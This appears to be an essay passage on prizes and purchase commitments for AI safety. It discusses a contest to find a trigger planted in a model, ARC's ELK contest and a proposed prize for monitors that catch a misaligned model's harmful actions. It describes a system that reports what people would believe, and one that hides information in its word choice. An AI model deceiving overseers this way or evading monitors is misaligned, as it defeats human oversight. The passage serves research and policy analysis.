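Organisers can make entries easier to check by planting the answer, as DARPA did. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger inside an AI model and asked people to find it. The organisers knew the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer immediately. However, a method that finds a planted trigger may not find a dangerous tendency that developed during training.

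Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. He considers instead a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, which a diverse panel of safety researchers would award once they agreed the problem was solved. But he thinks one big prize at the end would miss the many small improvements along the way. A reader replying to his post suggested a "Rolling Hindsight prize", in which juries would look back at each of ten years and reward whoever did most to make things go well. Each year would have ten prizes of $10 million, awarded from one to ten years later, for a total of $1 billion.

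Awarding a prize years after the research lets the jury judge it with hindsight, which helps because a method that looked clever in 2027 may have failed by 2030. But researchers still need money in 2027, and they can't easily predict what a jury will admire in 2037. They may also spend their time trying to impress likely jurors.

### A contest about getting AI to tell the truth

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explains the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People want to train the system to tell them whether a robber has taken the diamond.

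The robber might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may know about the screen, but the people watching do not. During training, these people reward answers that look correct to them. A system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to report what people would believe. Both kinds of system give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so training could produce either.

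ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, imagined situations in which earlier methods would produce a dishonest system. A proposal won at least $5,000 if none of them defeated it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed especially promising or required a new idea to defeat. When ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later proposals had to withstand that one too.

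ARC's prize was a clever way to reward progress on a problem that nobody could solve. It still required judgement, because ARC had to decide whether a counterexample was really new. ARC also kept discretion over the awards.

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. Nobody won $50,000. ARC had a counterexample for each of the main types of proposal, so none solved the problem in the worst case.

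One popular idea was to reward the system if its answers helped a second AI with some task, since true answers should contain more useful information. ARC replied that the system could earn this reward without being honest, by telling people only what they would believe while hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words.

ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar they would be. The duplicated effort still served one of ARC's main aims, which was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. $274,000 for 197 attempts seems like a good price for finding and training researchers.

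### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is designed to address what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company must build a factory to make a vaccine. Each dose costs $2 to produce, but the company must sell it for $4 to recover the cost of the factory. Once the factory exists, buyers can offer $2.10, and the company does better by accepting than by leaving the factory idle. The company expects this, so it doesn't build the factory. A binding promise made in advance can change its decision.

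In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, review its results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

Vaccine makers signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. The organisers expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund depended on how much of this it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, or 15 per cent of the need, so each was due $225 million from the fund. They received this money as an extra payment on their early sales.

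Tying the money to capacity was important. If the fund had added a fixed amount to the price of each dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, though more slowly.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached almost half of the children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives, but they point out that nobody knows what would have happened without the purchase commitment. They compare the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international alliance bought for poor countries without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. This is evidence that the commitment helped, although coverage of the two vaccines could have grown at different rates for many other reasons.

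The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge, so the scheme mainly paid companies to produce more of something that was close to working. The scheme is much weaker evidence that a purchase promise can lead to inventions nobody knows how to make yet, which include most of what alignment needs.

### A $100 million prize for AI safety

The large donations expected from AI fortunes led to proposals in 2026 for an AI safety prize of at least $100 million. That is a large sum compared with the roughly $570 million that Manifund's thirteen funders gave in 2025, but it would hardly change a frontier developer's plans. A developer might well collect the prize for research it was going to do anyway. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the frontier companies, who would also be more motivated by the money.

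Offering more money may not attract better entries. In a reply to Delaney, a commenter called Austin argues that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thinks a book review contest has been very good at finding talented writers, while some essay prizes on philanthropy that paid much more were less successful.

The proposal for a $100 million prize does not specify a target, and choosing one is the hardest part. One candidate is a monitor that uses a weak AI model to catch harmful actions by a stronger, misaligned one. Delaney thinks this is easier to measure than alignment, because organisers could require a minimum success rate and limit the computing power used.

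Poorly designed rules could still ruin the contest. A monitor that blocks every action catches all the harmful ones, so the rules must also limit false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which ten are harmful. If the rules allow false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless actions, people might have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms to find the ten harmful actions. A limit of 0.01 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 100, which is manageable.

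The organisers would also have to keep the tests secret, or entrants would build monitors that pass those tests and little else. They should pay an independent team to try to get harmful actions past each monitor. A monitor that works today may fail on the next generation of models, so the organisers could hold back half of the prize until the monitor has worked on models released a year later. Someone would have to persuade frontier developers to make those models available for testing.

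Delaney notes that a donor can invest prize money until somebody wins it. If the investment doubles, the donor can pay out twice as much as a grant would have provided. But entrants have to believe the money will still be there. If the FTX Future Fund had promised a prize payable in 2023, the winner would probably have received nothing. An independent body should therefore hold the prize money, and the rules should set a date after which the money goes elsewhere if nobody has won.

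### Subsidised purchases of safety tools

Another 2026 proposal is for donors to top up the price that AI developers pay for safety tools, such as interpretability software, that meet a specification. This would help with the problem of having only a handful of large buyers. Once a start-up has spent $20 million on a tool, those buyers can push the price down, so the start-up is in a similar position to the vaccine maker with a new factory.

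But extra copies of software cost almost nothing, so donors can't tie the money to factory capacity. They would have to pay for use, which is easy to fake. Suppose they add $4 to every $1 that a developer pays. A developer could buy $1 million worth of monitoring that it doesn't need, and the seller could secretly refund $1.5 million. The developer would make $500,000 and the seller would keep $3.5 million, all from the donors' $4 million. Donors would need independent evidence that the developer had used the tool on its most capable models and acted on the results.

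Requiring developers to pay part of the price is still useful. Kremer and colleagues think that such payments keep donors from wasting money on products that meet the specification but don't meet anyone's needs. The developer's share should be small, though, because the main benefit of a tool that prevents a catastrophe goes to other people. Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies will lobby for specifications that suit their own products and exclude their rivals. Sellers of safety tools would have the same incentive, so they shouldn't write the specification.

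Hardware looks more promising. Delaney's main example is a device that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones, an idea that the AI Futures Project has promoted. Engineers could describe in detail what the device must do, and donors could count how many a company had supplied. A contract for these devices could be quite similar to the one for vaccines. The table compares what the contract would need to specify with the requirements for a monitoring prize.

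| | Prize for an AI monitor | Purchase promise for the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Harmful actions caught, false alarms and computing cost | Training blocked, with a limit on how much finished models slow down |
| Test | Secret tests and an independent team of attackers | An independent laboratory that tries to tamper with the device |
| Payment | Stage payments, with part held back for later models | A fixed amount per device, tied to how many the maker can supply |
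| Who qualifies | Any team, or only those outside frontier developers | Makers that accept a maximum price, and an agreed list of data centres |
| Access for others | Winners publish their methods | Makers let inspectors examine the design |
| End date | The money goes elsewhere if nobody wins | The promise expires if nobody makes a working device |

But a subsidy would not make data centre owners want the device. If losing the ability to train models costs an owner $10 million a year, the owner would lose money on the device even if it were free. Demand would have to come from a law or an international agreement, just as audit laws create customers for safety tests. Donors could still pay a manufacturer to develop the device and be ready to produce, say, 10,000 a month. They would lose that money if governments never required the devices, but governments that did reach an agreement would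 not have to wait years for the hardware to enforce it.
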